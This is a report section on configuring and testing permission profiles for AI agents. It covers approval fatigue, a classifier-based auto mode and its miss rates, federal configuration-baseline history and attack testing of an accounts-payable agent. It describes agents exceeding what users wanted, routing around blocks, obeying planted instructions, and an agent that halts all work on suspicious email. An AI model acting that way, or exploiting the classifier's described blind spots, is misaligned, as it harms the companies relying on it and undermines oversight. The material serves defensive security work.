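Evidence from outside the company supports the same reading. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About 64% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as reading sensitive files or running destructive commands, without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Warnings may not help much, since developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without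 close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on volunteers' self-reports, and some quick approvals are reasonable.

Prompts can also fail people who do read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

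These habits are often called approval fatigue. People approve so many requests that they stop paying attention to them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with every request. In that model, sending every action to the reviewer is less safe than sending only some, because the reviewer has stopped reading by the time the important requests arrive. This result comes from a calculation rather than from observing real reviewers, but Anthropic has since tested something similar on people.

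### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, replaces most prompts with an automated check by a second AI model, called a classifier. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads and edits inside the project skip this check. The classifier judges most other actions quickly, then reasons more carefully about any that look suspicious. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking a person for approval.

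To compare the check with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Auto mode made its own decisions on the same commands.

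| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check blocked 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so having a person review what the check let through would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943, with 110 still getting past both.

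Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The check's performance stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random. People who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

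Anthropic ran the study and had a product to promote. The testers may have been careless because they had no project of their own to lose, although they knew someone was evaluating them. A gap of 75 percentage points is too large for modest biases to explain. But the experiment compared the check with people clicking through a stream of coding prompts, so we can't use it to estimate how many bad payments an accounts clerk would catch when approving five a day with the invoices on the desk.

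The 89% also doesn't apply to every kind of mistake. In an earlier test, Anthropic ran the check on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to "clean up" some code doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite a project's shared history. The classifier could make the same error if a manager told an accounts-payable agent to "sort out the Acme account" and it changed Acme's bank details. False alarms were rare in that test, with the check blocking about 40 (0.4%) of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff.

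### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also studied sessions of real use from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the ten-point severity scale, a 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live company database. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. There was a gap at every severity level Anthropic tested.

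These sessions are closer to ordinary work than the experiment, but they are weaker evidence of cause. Users chose their own mode, so those in auto mode may have had different skills or given the agent different tasks. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose 63 sessions in each mode caused serious harm, but the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because attempts that the check blocked also raised flags. The rates would then be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the amount of harm was the same. Anthropic doesn't publish the counts that would rule this out. Because the 6.3% covers only flagged sessions, it isn't the rate of serious harm in all manual sessions.

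The two results agree and have different weaknesses, so it is reasonable to conclude that auto mode is safer than manual approval as most developers practise it. It is not yet clear whether it is safer than careful approval. Anthropic wrote in March that for people who review every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

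### The change of default

Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that auto mode would become the default. From 14 August, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen something else. Users who had set another default might see a one-time prompt asking whether they wanted to switch.

Enterprise customers and people who reach Claude Code through the API or a cloud provider stayed on manual approval at first, which gave administrators time to review the change. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* states that from version 2.1.283, auto mode is the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, no longer only on certain plans. That version was out by 28 September, when Aleinikov (2026) described it in *Claude Code Modes Compared*. On 22 October Anthropic said auto mode would become the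 default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before the change reached their organisations.

Auto mode also ignores users' broadest allow rules. An allow rule normally takes effect before the classifier checks the command, so a rule that permits all Python programs would let the riskiest commands run unchecked. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, still work. Claude Code doesn't edit the settings file, and the broad rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. Anthropic admits that its list of dangerous rules will always be incomplete.

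### When a vendor should override local choices

One argument for setting those rules aside is that many users wrote them to stop the prompts, without judging every Python program safe. Auto mode already stops most of the prompts, so the rules are no longer needed for that purpose but would still disable the check. Anthropic can also see patterns across a huge number of sessions, whereas one developer may go years without a serious accident and conclude that a broad rule does no harm. Users who want their rules back can change mode.

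However, the person who wrote the rule may know something that Anthropic doesn't. A developer who runs the agent on a disposable machine with no passwords and no network connection can safely allow everything, and a check that blocks a command there only wastes time. A company that has tested its profile and had it approved also needs the same file to produce the same behaviour next month.

Vendors also make mistakes. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, describes an update of 1 July 2026 that let the agent continue if a person didn't answer its request for input within 60 seconds. Alders reports that the documentation was updated only afterwards. A company that relied on the agent waiting for an answer would have lost that safeguard through a routine update.

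Anthropic also has a commercial interest in auto mode. It sells access to the agent, and it reports that teams and enterprises using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). It therefore gains from fewer interruptions whether or not they make anyone safer. This doesn't discredit the safety results, but it is a good reason to want someone else to replicate them.

A vendor has a much better case for tightening local settings without asking than for loosening them. Somebody who is wrongly restricted loses time and complains, but the company using the agent may learn that a rule was wrongly loosened only after an accident. Suspending the broad allow rules is justified because the restriction is temporary and the user can reverse it. The new default is harder to judge because it tightens settings for some users and loosens them for others. It adds a check for users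 who had been approving everything, but removes one for careful users who had never recorded a preference because manual approval was already the default. Anthropic shows a notice when the new default first takes effect, which helps, but asking those careful users to choose would have been better. The delay for enterprise customers was sensible because their administrators may have written manual approval into policies and contracts.

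An organisation that wants its choice to survive such changes should set it explicitly, even if it matches the current default, because a setting left at the default will change if the vendor changes the default. Administrators can fix the starting mode for everyone and remove auto mode so that nobody can select it.

### What to allow, ask about and forbid

"Ask" looks like the safe middle option, and people choose it when they are unsure. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on actions that a model referred to them. A third wrote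 rules in advance, choosing allow, ask or never for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They stopped about 40% of the excess actions, while the group that decided everything case by case stopped about 60%. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 at a prompt. For private information, "never" would have stopped every excess action without blocking anything the task needed, but only 10 of the 35 rule-writers chose it. No real money or data was at stake, and Yan can't tell why this group approved more. Still, an "ask" rule only postpones the decision, often until the person is busy.

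An automated check can also fail at the last step, when a person decides. In the group that relied on a model, the model referred all seven excess actions to a person, and people approved 46% of them. Claude Code's check normally blocks the action instead and makes the agent find another way.

Wu and colleagues recommend letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and never allowing some. A company can turn that into rules by taking each action in the following order:

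1. Forbid it if the job never requires it. For the accounts-payable agent, a prompt about a web page can only produce a mistake.
2. Allow it if it is routine and the company can easily undo it. Reading an invoice or drafting a ledger entry belongs here.
3. Ask if the action could do serious harm and a person can check it against something the agent can't alter. A clerk can phone a supplier about new bank details on a number that was already on file.
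4. If the action is risky and nobody could judge it from a prompt, don't ask. Few clerks can tell what a script will do, so the company should block scripts or run them in a sandbox that contains nothing valuable.
5. Where an agent's work is too varied for a complete list, use an automated check for the remainder and keep firm rules for the worst outcomes.

If a company needs a limit to hold every time, such as a ban on sending payments, it should use a deny rule that administrators control. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that ask and deny rules in the permission settings take effect before the classifier, so the classifier can't approve an action they cover. Instructions to the classifier are less binding, because a developer's personal exception can override some of the organisation's instructions, and a limit stated in conversation can be lost when the software shortens a long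 session.

Each remaining prompt should show the consequence of the action. In the bank-details fraud, a prompt that added "this account number changed a week ago" would have given the clerk a reason to stop. The company can also reduce the number of prompts without giving up human approval. If the agent requests 60 payments a day, the clerk could approve them from one daily list, with new accounts and unusual sums at the top.

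Teams should agree on these rules together, because limits set by individuals depend more on who is using the agent than on the work it does. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much freedom they gave their agents, while the type of work explained only 2.1%. The company can also use the rules staff write to find badly set defaults. If several people write the same allow rule in the first month, the default probably requires approval for something it should permit, and a narrow official rule allowing it will be safer than the broad ones staff write for themselves.

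## Rolling a profile out, recording exceptions and keeping it current

An organisation should introduce a profile in stages, because even a sensible profile usually blocks some legitimate work. The organisation should also record a reason and an end date for every exception, because temporary changes otherwise tend to become permanent. The clearest evidence for both comes from the Federal Desktop Core Configuration (FDCC), a set of Windows settings that the US government imposed on its agencies in 2007.

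### The Federal Desktop Core Configuration

The FDCC grew out of a US Air Force programme. In 2004 the Air Force began moving more than 525,000 desktop computers to three standard configurations, according to Nextgov's *OMB to require standard Windows desktop configuration* (2007). The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then extended the approach to the whole government in a short memo, Johnson's *Implementation of Commonly Accepted Security Configurations for Windows Operating Systems* (2007). Agencies had to send in draft plans by 1 May 2007 and adopt the settings by 1 February 2008.

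OMB wanted better security and lower costs. It required agencies to apply every setting to their Windows XP and Vista desktops and laptops. Agencies had to document any deviation and have a designated official approve it. They also had to monitor their computers with a NIST-validated scanning tool, write the settings into contracts for new software, and report their progress to NIST by 31 March 2008.

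GAO, the government's auditor, found in *Information Security* (2010) that the timetable was unrealistic. Agencies had to submit plans about three months before they saw the settings. NIST published a test version in July 2007 and released version 1.0 in June 2008, four months after the deadline for adopting it. Version 1.0 had 674 settings, covering two versions of Windows and some related software. OMB had told NIST to drop 40 others, partly because agencies had reported trouble with them. Only one scanning tool passed validation in time for the agencies' reports.

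Some agencies also started late. TIGTA, the inspector general for the tax service (IRS), audited its progress in *Progress Has Been Slow in Implementing Federal Security Configurations on Employee Computers* (2009). The IRS set up a project team only a week before the deadline because some officials had assumed that its computers already complied. It installed the first 102 settings nine months late, and by December 2008 it had installed 205 of the 254 that TIGTA counted. The team's list of software to test was incomplete, and the IRS had no automated tool to detect later changes to the settings.

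### Which settings broke work

By September 2009, none of the 24 major agencies had applied every setting to all the computers the order covered. Each had written its own version of the baseline, in some cases changing up to a fifth of the settings. Eleven had finished installing their versions. GAO obtained lists of exceptions from 23 agencies. All of them had loosened at least one setting, and six had loosened 40 or more.

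| What the setting controls | Agencies that loosened it (of 23) |
|---|---|
| Whether computers must use encryption that meets federal standards | 21 |
| Whether a computer always signs its network messages digitally | 17 |
| What happens when someone installs an uncertified device driver | 16 |
| Who can connect to the computer over the network | 11 |
| Minimum password length | 11 |

Officials told GAO that the settings had interfered with custom programs and network printing, and had blocked legitimate government websites. Some settings stopped administrators from doing their jobs or helping users remotely. Settings also affected one another, so staff struggled to work out which one had caused a fault.

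When 21 of 23 agencies loosen the same setting, the setting most likely doesn't suit the software they all use. OMB could learn this only by collecting and comparing the exceptions. An agent vendor could do the same with its customers' exceptions, and a large company with its departments'.

The FDCC may still have improved security. Officials at two agencies credited it with protecting their computers from recent malicious software. But neither OMB nor the agencies had measured whether it reduced security risks or costs, so the audits are much better evidence of how the rollout went than of its benefits.

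### Exceptions that nobody could judge

Nineteen of the 23 agencies had fully documented their exceptions, and 16 of all 24 agencies had a policy for approving them. The quality of the records varied, partly because OMB had never made clear whether an exception could be permanent. One agency concluded that the rules allowed no exceptions. Others took full implementation to mean applying 85% to 95% of the settings.

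At the Treasury, the central technology office counted exceptions without recording what they were. Treasury OIG's *Information Technology* (2009) describes a bureau that reported 11 exceptions for April 2008. The inspectors could confirm the number, but the office had no record of which settings the bureau had changed or why, so it could not tell harmless adjustments from serious weaknesses. The inspectors recommended recording each setting's name and description, the reason for the exception and the expected date of a fix, and then judging whether the exception was legitimate. The Treasury agreed, and GAO's audit a year later listed it among the agencies that documented their exceptions.

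Judging exceptions one at a time can miss the risk they create together. GAO gave the example of a computer with short passwords, wireless access, and permission for several users to connect over the network. An official might reasonably accept any one of these, but the combination makes it much easier for a stranger to get in. Many agencies approved exceptions individually or left approval to component offices that kept no central list. OMB had required approval without explaining how to assess the risk, so GAO asked it to issue guidance that covered combinations of exceptions.

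GAO marked that request as implemented in 2012, after OMB made a council of agencies' technology chiefs responsible for guidance on the FDCC's successor. GAO's published explanation doesn't mention guidance on combined risk. GAO also closed its recommendation that the Interior Department finish installing its baseline, because the department had applied 73% of the settings. Interior may never have intended to apply the rest, but a reader who saw only "implemented" would probably expect more than 73%.

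### What later mandates changed

The United States Government Configuration Baseline replaced the FDCC, and agencies gained a larger role in setting requirements and deadlines. Progress was still uneven. In 2013, inspectors at the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services reported that the Windows settings were not fully in place and that some exceptions lacked documentation.

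The government tried again in December 2024, this time for cloud software. CISA's *BOD 25-01* requires civilian agencies to apply secure settings to cloud services, starting with Microsoft 365. The directive corrects several of the FDCC's mistakes.

| | FDCC | BOD 25-01 |
|---|---|---|
| Settings available | Four months after the order | When CISA issued the order |
| Scanning tool | Agencies had to acquire one | CISA supplies one |
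| What is compulsory | Every setting | Only settings marked "shall" |
| Exceptions | Agencies kept lists in their own ways | Agencies enter them in the scanning tool, with a reason |
| Old baselines | No schedule for new versions | A baseline lapses if CISA doesn't update it within a year |
| Full compliance | None of 24 major agencies, 19 months after the deadline | 24 of 102 agencies, eight months after the deadline |

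The last row comes from *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026), which describes an inspector general's report. At the June 2025 deadline, 88 of the 102 agencies had not applied all the required settings, and 78 still had not by February 2026. Some had yet to enforce multi-factor authentication or block outdated login methods.

The inspector general blamed CISA's lack of power to enforce its directives. That may be part of the explanation, but OMB, which oversees agencies' budgets, had even less success with the FDCC. Cost may matter too, since some of the cloud settings need licences an agency may not have bought. The measure is also strict, because an agency that misses one compulsory setting counts the same as one that misses them all.

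Under the directive, an agency's responsible official can accept the risk of an exception. The agency then marks the setting as omitted in the scanning tool's configuration file, with a reason and an optional end date. CISA warns that omitting settings can create blind spots. A company that uses AI agents can avoid this by having its scanner check for the temporary value instead of skipping the setting. If the company has raised an action limit from 50 to 200, the scanner should still flag a limit of 500.

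### Introducing a profile in stages

One agency in GAO's audit applied the settings without testing them, ran into problems, and began testing first. Officials at four agencies spoke of the benefits of introducing the settings gradually or of the need to do so. This is testimony from a few organisations, with no comparison group, but a staged rollout is cheap and its logic applies equally to agents. The accounts-payable company could proceed as follows:

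1. **List the agents and all their tasks.** The list should include work that happens only at the end of a month or year. The IRS could not test software that was missing from its list.
2. **Observe before blocking.** The company runs the new profile in a mode that records violations but lets the calls through, for long enough to include at least one month-end. It enforces a few rules from the first day, including the clerk's approval of payments and of changes to bank details, because recording a fraudulent payment doesn't stop it.
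3. **Read the log with somebody who knows the work.** Some recorded violations will be legitimate tasks that the profile should allow. Others will be mistakes by the agent or the result of planted instructions, so the company shouldn't permit a call just because the agent attempted it.
4. **Start blocking with a small group.** One team turns on a few settings at a time, which makes it easier to trace a fault to its cause. This stage also reveals how the agent reacts to a refusal. It may stop, or it may look for another way to do the same thing, and a log-only trial can't show which.
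5. **Extend the profile to the other agents.** Clerks need a quick way to report blocked work, and administrators need the previous version in case they have to go back to it.
6. **Put the profile in force before any new agent starts work.** CISA requires the same for new cloud services. A company can enforce this more easily than CISA can, because it can refuse to give an agent a login to the ledger until the settings are in place.

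The observation stage is risky because the agent runs with looser limits while the company watches. If the agent handles large sums, the company could instead run it on copies of old invoices and a test ledger. The company would learn less about unusual requests, but mistakes wouldn't lose any money.

### A good and a bad exception record

An exception record needs an owner, a reason, a substitute control and an end date. The fields recommended to the Treasury cover the reason and the date. The owner has to act when the end date arrives, and the substitute control reduces the risk until then.

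Take the earlier example of raising the accounts-payable agent's action limit from 50 to 200 for the January backlog, when a batch of invoices takes about 180 tool calls. Here are two ways to record the change:

| Field | Bad record | Good record |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | "Agent limits relaxed" | Action limit raised from 50 to 200 tool calls per task |
| Scope | Blank | Year-end backlog only; other tasks keep the limit of 50 |
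| Reason | "Business need" | Backlog batches take about 180 calls |
| Added risk | Blank | A mistake could affect four times as many records before the task stops |
| Owner | "IT" | Head of accounts payable |
| Approval | "Agreed by phone" | Finance director, 4 January |
| Substitute control | Blank | No payments during backlog tasks; a clerk checks 20 entries from every batch |
| End date | "Until further notice" | 31 January, when the software restores the limit of 50 |

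An office that only counted exceptions, as the Treasury's did, would count one for either record. By June, though, nobody reading the bad record could tell which limit had changed or whether the agent still needed the change. With the good record, the limit would have returned to 50 in January unless the head of accounts payable had asked for more time and explained why.

Suppose the company is also correcting its supplier records that month, and a different manager suspends the ledger's hold on changes to bank details. Each exception may look acceptable to the person who approves it. But with both exceptions in force, one malicious email could lead the agent to change the bank details of dozens of suppliers in a single task, and no clerk would have to confirm the changes. The person approving an exception should therefore see every other exception open for the same agent. Reading a short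 list takes a minute, and if the list is too long to read, that is a sign the profile needs revising.

The company should also change the profile if it keeps renewing the same exception. For example, if the backlog returns every January, the company should add a higher limit for year-end batches to the approved settings.

### What public agent settings contain

Kapner and colleagues scanned 2,660 published setups in September and found a security exposure in 409 of them (15.4%). Some had more than one kind.

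| Exposure | Setups |
|---|---|
| An outside tool with no fixed version | 260 (9.8%) |
| A skill, or reusable set of instructions, that approves broad tool use in advance | 101 (3.8%) |
| Broad permission to run commands in the settings | 67 (2.5%) |

An exposure here is a line in a file that a maintainer should review. Some flagged setups may be safe in practice, for example because the agent runs in a sandbox. The scan also missed some risks because its rules left out certain build tools that can execute code.

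The error over the `find` command, described earlier, shows how difficult it is to check even a file. Kapner and colleagues had written a second program to confirm the scanner's results, and it agreed with the scanner on almost 99% of the findings it could settle. But the team had written both programs with the same mistaken idea of what Claude Code's rule allowed, so comparing them could not reveal the mistake. The team found it when they consulted the product's documentation. Correcting it reduced the number of setups with broad permission to run commands from 83 to 67, so the error had inflated that count by almost a quarter.

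A company can make the same mistake if one administrator writes both a rule and the script that checks it. A better check is to have the agent attempt the forbidden command in a safe environment and see whether the product stops it.

Madatha's June study of 6,145 agent configuration files found that only 0.5% declared any permissions and that 58% had a single commit, meaning that nobody had changed the file since adding it to the repository. By comparison, only 14% of the files that define automated jobs on GitHub had a single commit.

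Much of the difference in commits comes from age. The median agent file was four months old and the median job file 17 months old, so people had far less time to revise the agent files. Madatha adjusted for this by dividing each file's commits by its age in months. The median was then 0.4 commits a month for agent files and 0.6 for job files. Among files created since the start of 2024, the medians were 0.4 and 0.75.

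The adjustment counts the commit that created the file, which inflates the rate for young files. A month-old file that nobody has touched since it was created scores 1.0 a month, higher than the typical job file. The true gap in revisions may therefore be wider than 0.4 against 0.6.

The revision figures suggest that many people write or copy an agent's settings once and then leave them alone. But a file with few revisions hasn't necessarily been neglected. A short file may have been right from the start, and a person can review a file and decide it is still correct without leaving any record. Almost nine in ten of the agent files were also for one product, Claude Code. Madatha, who was promoting a tool for managing such files, treats the figures as indicative.

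### Why usage data show far more broad permissions

About 2.5% of published setups gave broad permission to run commands, but in Anthropic's figures nearly half of active command-line users had rules of that kind. The two figures can both be right, because one is a share of published setups and the other is a share of active users.

Part of the gap arises because the researchers divided by all 2,660 setups, most of which had no settings file in which such a permission could appear. Among the 533 that had a settings file or a hook (a script that runs at set points in the agent's work), the share was 12.6%.

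The rest probably comes from where people keep their rules. The broad rules that developers accept to stop permission prompts can stay in personal settings on their own computers, outside the published project. People who share a setup also have a reason to tidy it first, since strangers will read it. And a repository counts once however many people use it, while Anthropic counted users.

Repository studies are therefore useful for judging what somebody gets by copying a stranger's setup, and usage data for judging what agents can do on people's machines. A company that wants to know its own exposure should check its staff's machines, because the approved file in its code repository won't show any rules that staff have added since.

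### Keeping the profile current

Drift was already a problem for ordinary computers. Some agencies in GAO's audit scanned their machines every week or two, while others scanned quarterly or yearly. Some scanned only test machines, and scans of the office network could miss the laptops of people who worked elsewhere. An agent's settings can drift much faster, because a user can add a permanent permission with one click mid-task. A company should check daily that the settings in force on every machine match the approved ones, which software can do cheaply.

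Comparing files won't detect every change, because a product update can change what a setting does without changing the file. For example, Claude Code has a setting that skips permission checks, and since version 2.1.257 it has had no effect when it appears in a project's own settings. That update made the product safer, but another could make it less safe. Similarly, if a setup names an outside tool without a version, the agent may run new code after the tool's maker releases an update, even if nobody has edited the settings. Kapner and colleagues recommend specifying an exact version and reviewing each update before adopting it.

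The approved profile can also become outdated even if every machine still matches it. The accounts-payable company might start paying suppliers through a new bank, or replace the model that runs the agent. CISA's rule that a baseline lapses after a year without an update is sensible, but a year is too long for coding agents, whose rules changed form within one quarter of 2026. A company could review its profile every three months, and also whenever it changes the model, adds a tool or gives the agent a new task. It should record the date and the reviewer's name even when nothing changes, so that a later reader can tell the profile was checked and not forgotten.

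## Testing whether the profile works

A compliance scan shows whether an agent's settings match the approved profile, but not whether the profile prevents harm or leaves the agent able to do its job. An organisation has to test for those by running the agent on realistic tasks and attacking it, both with and without the profile. Published tests of this kind show that a setting can make a large difference with one model and almost none with another. They also show that a small test proves little, even when every attack fails.

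### Four questions about one rule

Take the rule that a clerk must approve every payment by the accounts-payable agent. A tester can ask four separate questions about it.

| Question | How to find out | Does a compliance scan answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the settings file contain the rule? | Read the file | Yes |
| Is the rule in force? | Have the agent request a payment in a test system and see whether the software asks a clerk | Only if the scan queries the running software |
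| Does the rule stop the harm? | Attack the agent and see where the money goes | No |
| Can the agent still do its job? | Give it a normal week's invoices | No |

A profile that passes one test may still fail the next. For example, Claude Code's auto mode ignores broad allow rules, but the settings file still lists them. A listed protection that isn't in force is more dangerous, because the company then relies on approvals that never happen. A checking program can also misread the file, as Kapner and colleagues' scanner did.

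A rule can be in force and still fail to stop the harm, as the approval rule did in the bank-details fraud. A rule that refused every payment would have stopped the fraud, but the company couldn't have paid its bills. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) found a milder version of this problem when they ran coding agents in a restrictive sandbox. They saw no harm from their attacks, but the agents completed only 6 of 8 ordinary tasks in one set and 12 of 24 in another.

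### Why a score of 90% can mislead

Suppose the company scans its agent against the tailored profile and finds that nine of the ten settings match. Somebody switched off the tenth, the clerk's approval for payments, during a busy week and never switched it back on. The agent scores 90%, the same as it would if its only fault were an action limit of 60 instead of 50.

A loss-weighted score separates the two cases. For each setting, the company estimates the chance that leaving it out would lead to a loss within a year and multiplies that chance by the size of the loss. The figures below are invented.

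| Setting | Chance of a loss without it | Size of loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 20% | €300,000 | €60,000 |
| Ledger write | 10% | €150,000 | €15,000 |
| Stored passwords | 2% | €400,000 | €8,000 |
| Outgoing email | 5% | €100,000 | €5,000 |
| Other six settings together | | | €12,000 |
| Total | | | €100,000 |

The score is the expected loss covered by the settings in force, divided by the total expected loss. Without the payments rule, it is €40,000 ÷ €100,000, or 40%. If the payments rule were in place and only the action limit were faulty, the score would be 98%, because the action limit accounts for €2,000 of the last group.

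The weights are the weakest part of the profile. A company can base them on its own records, insurance claims or experts' estimates. Its own records are the most relevant, but few companies have had enough incidents to calculate a rate, and agents are too new for insurers to have much data.

Experts' general opinions don't help much either. Axon, Erola and colleagues asked 30 security practitioners to rate the 20 CIS Controls of the time (*Practitioners' Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness*, 2021). Most rated every control effective or very effective. When each could name up to three as the most effective, the top two controls got only seven votes each. A company will get better weights by asking its finance staff specific questions, such as how many fake invoices arrived last year and how much the company could lose in a single payment.

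It should also try more than one estimate of the chance of a payment loss. At 5% instead of 20%, the expected loss falls to €15,000 and the score without the rule rises from 40% to 73%. The range is wide, but either score is a clearer warning than 90%.

Adding up the weights also assumes that the effect of each setting doesn't depend on the others. As with combined exceptions, losing both the ledger's hold on new bank details and the clerk's approval of payments could weaken protection by more than the sum of their weights.

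Both scores are easy to game. A manager could split the logging rule into five smaller rules, and the agent would then meet 13 of 14 settings and score 93% with payments still unprotected. This wouldn't change the weighted score, because the five rules share the weight of the original one. But a manager who sees a weighted score of 40% can raise it by lowering the estimated likelihood of payment fraud.

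The finance department should set the weights before the scan, and the person responsible for the agent's score shouldn't be able to change them. The company should also treat a few settings as pass or fail. If the payments rule is missing, that should appear at the top of the report, whatever the score.

### Problems that remain under perfect compliance

Restoring the payments rule would bring both scores to 100% because the agent would then match the profile, but the profile itself may have gaps. In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues looked for such gaps in three US standards by assuming that an organisation followed each one perfectly and asking what could still go wrong.

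The standards were the IRS's rules for protecting tax information (Publication 1075), the payment-card standard PCI DSS and the electricity-grid standard CIP 007-6. Six researchers with an average of 14 years' experience in security read the tax rules line by line. Each recorded problems independently, and the team kept only those that everyone accepted. Smaller groups then read the other two standards.

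The researchers rated how likely each problem was, from unlikely to frequent, and how severe it would be, from negligible to catastrophic. They then used a matrix to combine the two ratings into a level of risk.

| Standard | Controls | Problems found | Extremely high risk | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 | 309 | 81 | 2 | 13 | 32 | 34 |
| PCI DSS | 851 | 46 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 16 |
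| CIP 007-6 | 79 | 21 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 3 | 25 | 60 | 60 |

About half of the problems (76) were missing steps in a process. For instance, the grid standard didn't require operators to test software patches before installing them on live power systems. Another 45 could lead directly to a data breach. The tax rules let technicians restore a backup without checking it, so they might also restore an intruder's access. In 24 cases the wording was ambiguous, and three controls were impossible to enforce, including one that required office-style physical security in remote workers' homes.

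Four compliance experts then reviewed 49 of the problems. They confirmed 36, called ten plausible and rejected three. The sample favoured the most serious problems, so the same proportions may not hold for all 148. Two of the rejections came from New York City's cybersecurity agency, which already did more than the tax rules required. All four experts had seen auditors use these documents as line-by-line checklists.

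The payment-card standard even rewarded organisations for leaving out a control. Two of its sections required extra checks only where an organisation used wireless scanning or automated monitoring, so an organisation that used neither could not fail those checks. An agent profile would have the same flaw if it penalised companies for failing to review their logs but not for keeping no logs at all.

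The standards bodies responded very differently when Stevens and colleagues reported the problems. The payment-card council had already changed one section in its draft of the next version and was considering other changes. The expert who had helped write the grid standards said future working groups would discuss the findings, but a new version was years away. The tax service sent only automated replies to nine attempts to contact it over three months. US-CERT and MITRE, which help catalogue software flaws, said flaws in a compliance document were outside the catalogue's scope.

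The study shows that full compliance can leave serious gaps, but not how often those gaps lead to incidents. The researchers read each standard on its own, although other rules may cover some of the gaps. Partly for this reason, the expert on the grid standards rated the problems as less likely than the researchers had. The payment-card expert rated problems as more severe. Loss weights can also vary depending on whom a company asks.

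### The same tasks under three profiles

The direct way to test an agent profile is to run the agent on the same tasks and attacks with no profile, with the stock profile and with the tailored one. The runs with no profile show how much harm the model avoids by itself. The company should use a test ledger with no real money, the same version of the model throughout, and a fresh copy of the data for every run.

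Here is what the accounts-payable company might find with 100 ordinary tasks and 40 attacks. The results are invented.

| Measure | No profile | Stock profile | Tailored profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed if the clerk approves everything | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| Attacks that succeed if the clerk refuses every harmful request | 18 | 7 | 1 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 95 | 94 | 89 |
| Legitimate actions wrongly blocked | 0 | 1 | 8 |
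| Prompts per task | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The first two rows are separate because a prompt protects the company only if the clerk refuses, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment didn't refuse. A real clerk's results will probably fall between the two rows, and the gap between them shows how much the profile relies on the clerk.

The tailored profile is clearly safer here, but the agent completes five fewer tasks with it than with the stock profile. The company should look at the eight blocked actions before it loosens any rules. Perhaps six of them were blocked because some suppliers still send bills to the purchasing manager's mailbox, which the agent can't read. The company could forward those bills to the invoices mailbox and keep the rule unchanged.

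A test also has to define a successful attack carefully. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into enforced rules. In a benchmark of banking tasks, the measured success rate of attacks on one model fell from 46.5% to zero. Planted instructions still caused some payments to payees the user already had on file, but the benchmark didn't count these as successful attacks. The accounts-payable company should compare every payment and supplier record with what the task required, including payments to known payees.

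A test of the profile should count completed tasks both with and without attacks, as *AGENTCAP* (2026) does. An agent that stops work whenever it reads a suspicious email won't lose any money, but anyone who can email it can stop the accounts department's work.

Technical failures need a separate count too. If the test ledger crashes during an attack, the attack fails for a reason unrelated to the profile. *PACE* (2026) reports such failures separately and removes a result from its main table if they exceed 5%.

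A strict profile may make an agent more expensive to run without clearly reducing the number of tasks it completes. In *Permission Denied* (2026), the model GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the same coding tasks under several policies. Its success rate was 82.5% with no extra limits and 79.3% under a strict policy derived from NIST guidance, a difference that could be due to chance. But the cost of running the model rose 24%, from $41.65 to $51.67. These figures cover only the 82 tasks that were still possible under the strict policy. A company should also count the tasks that its profile makes impossible, because its staff will have to do them.

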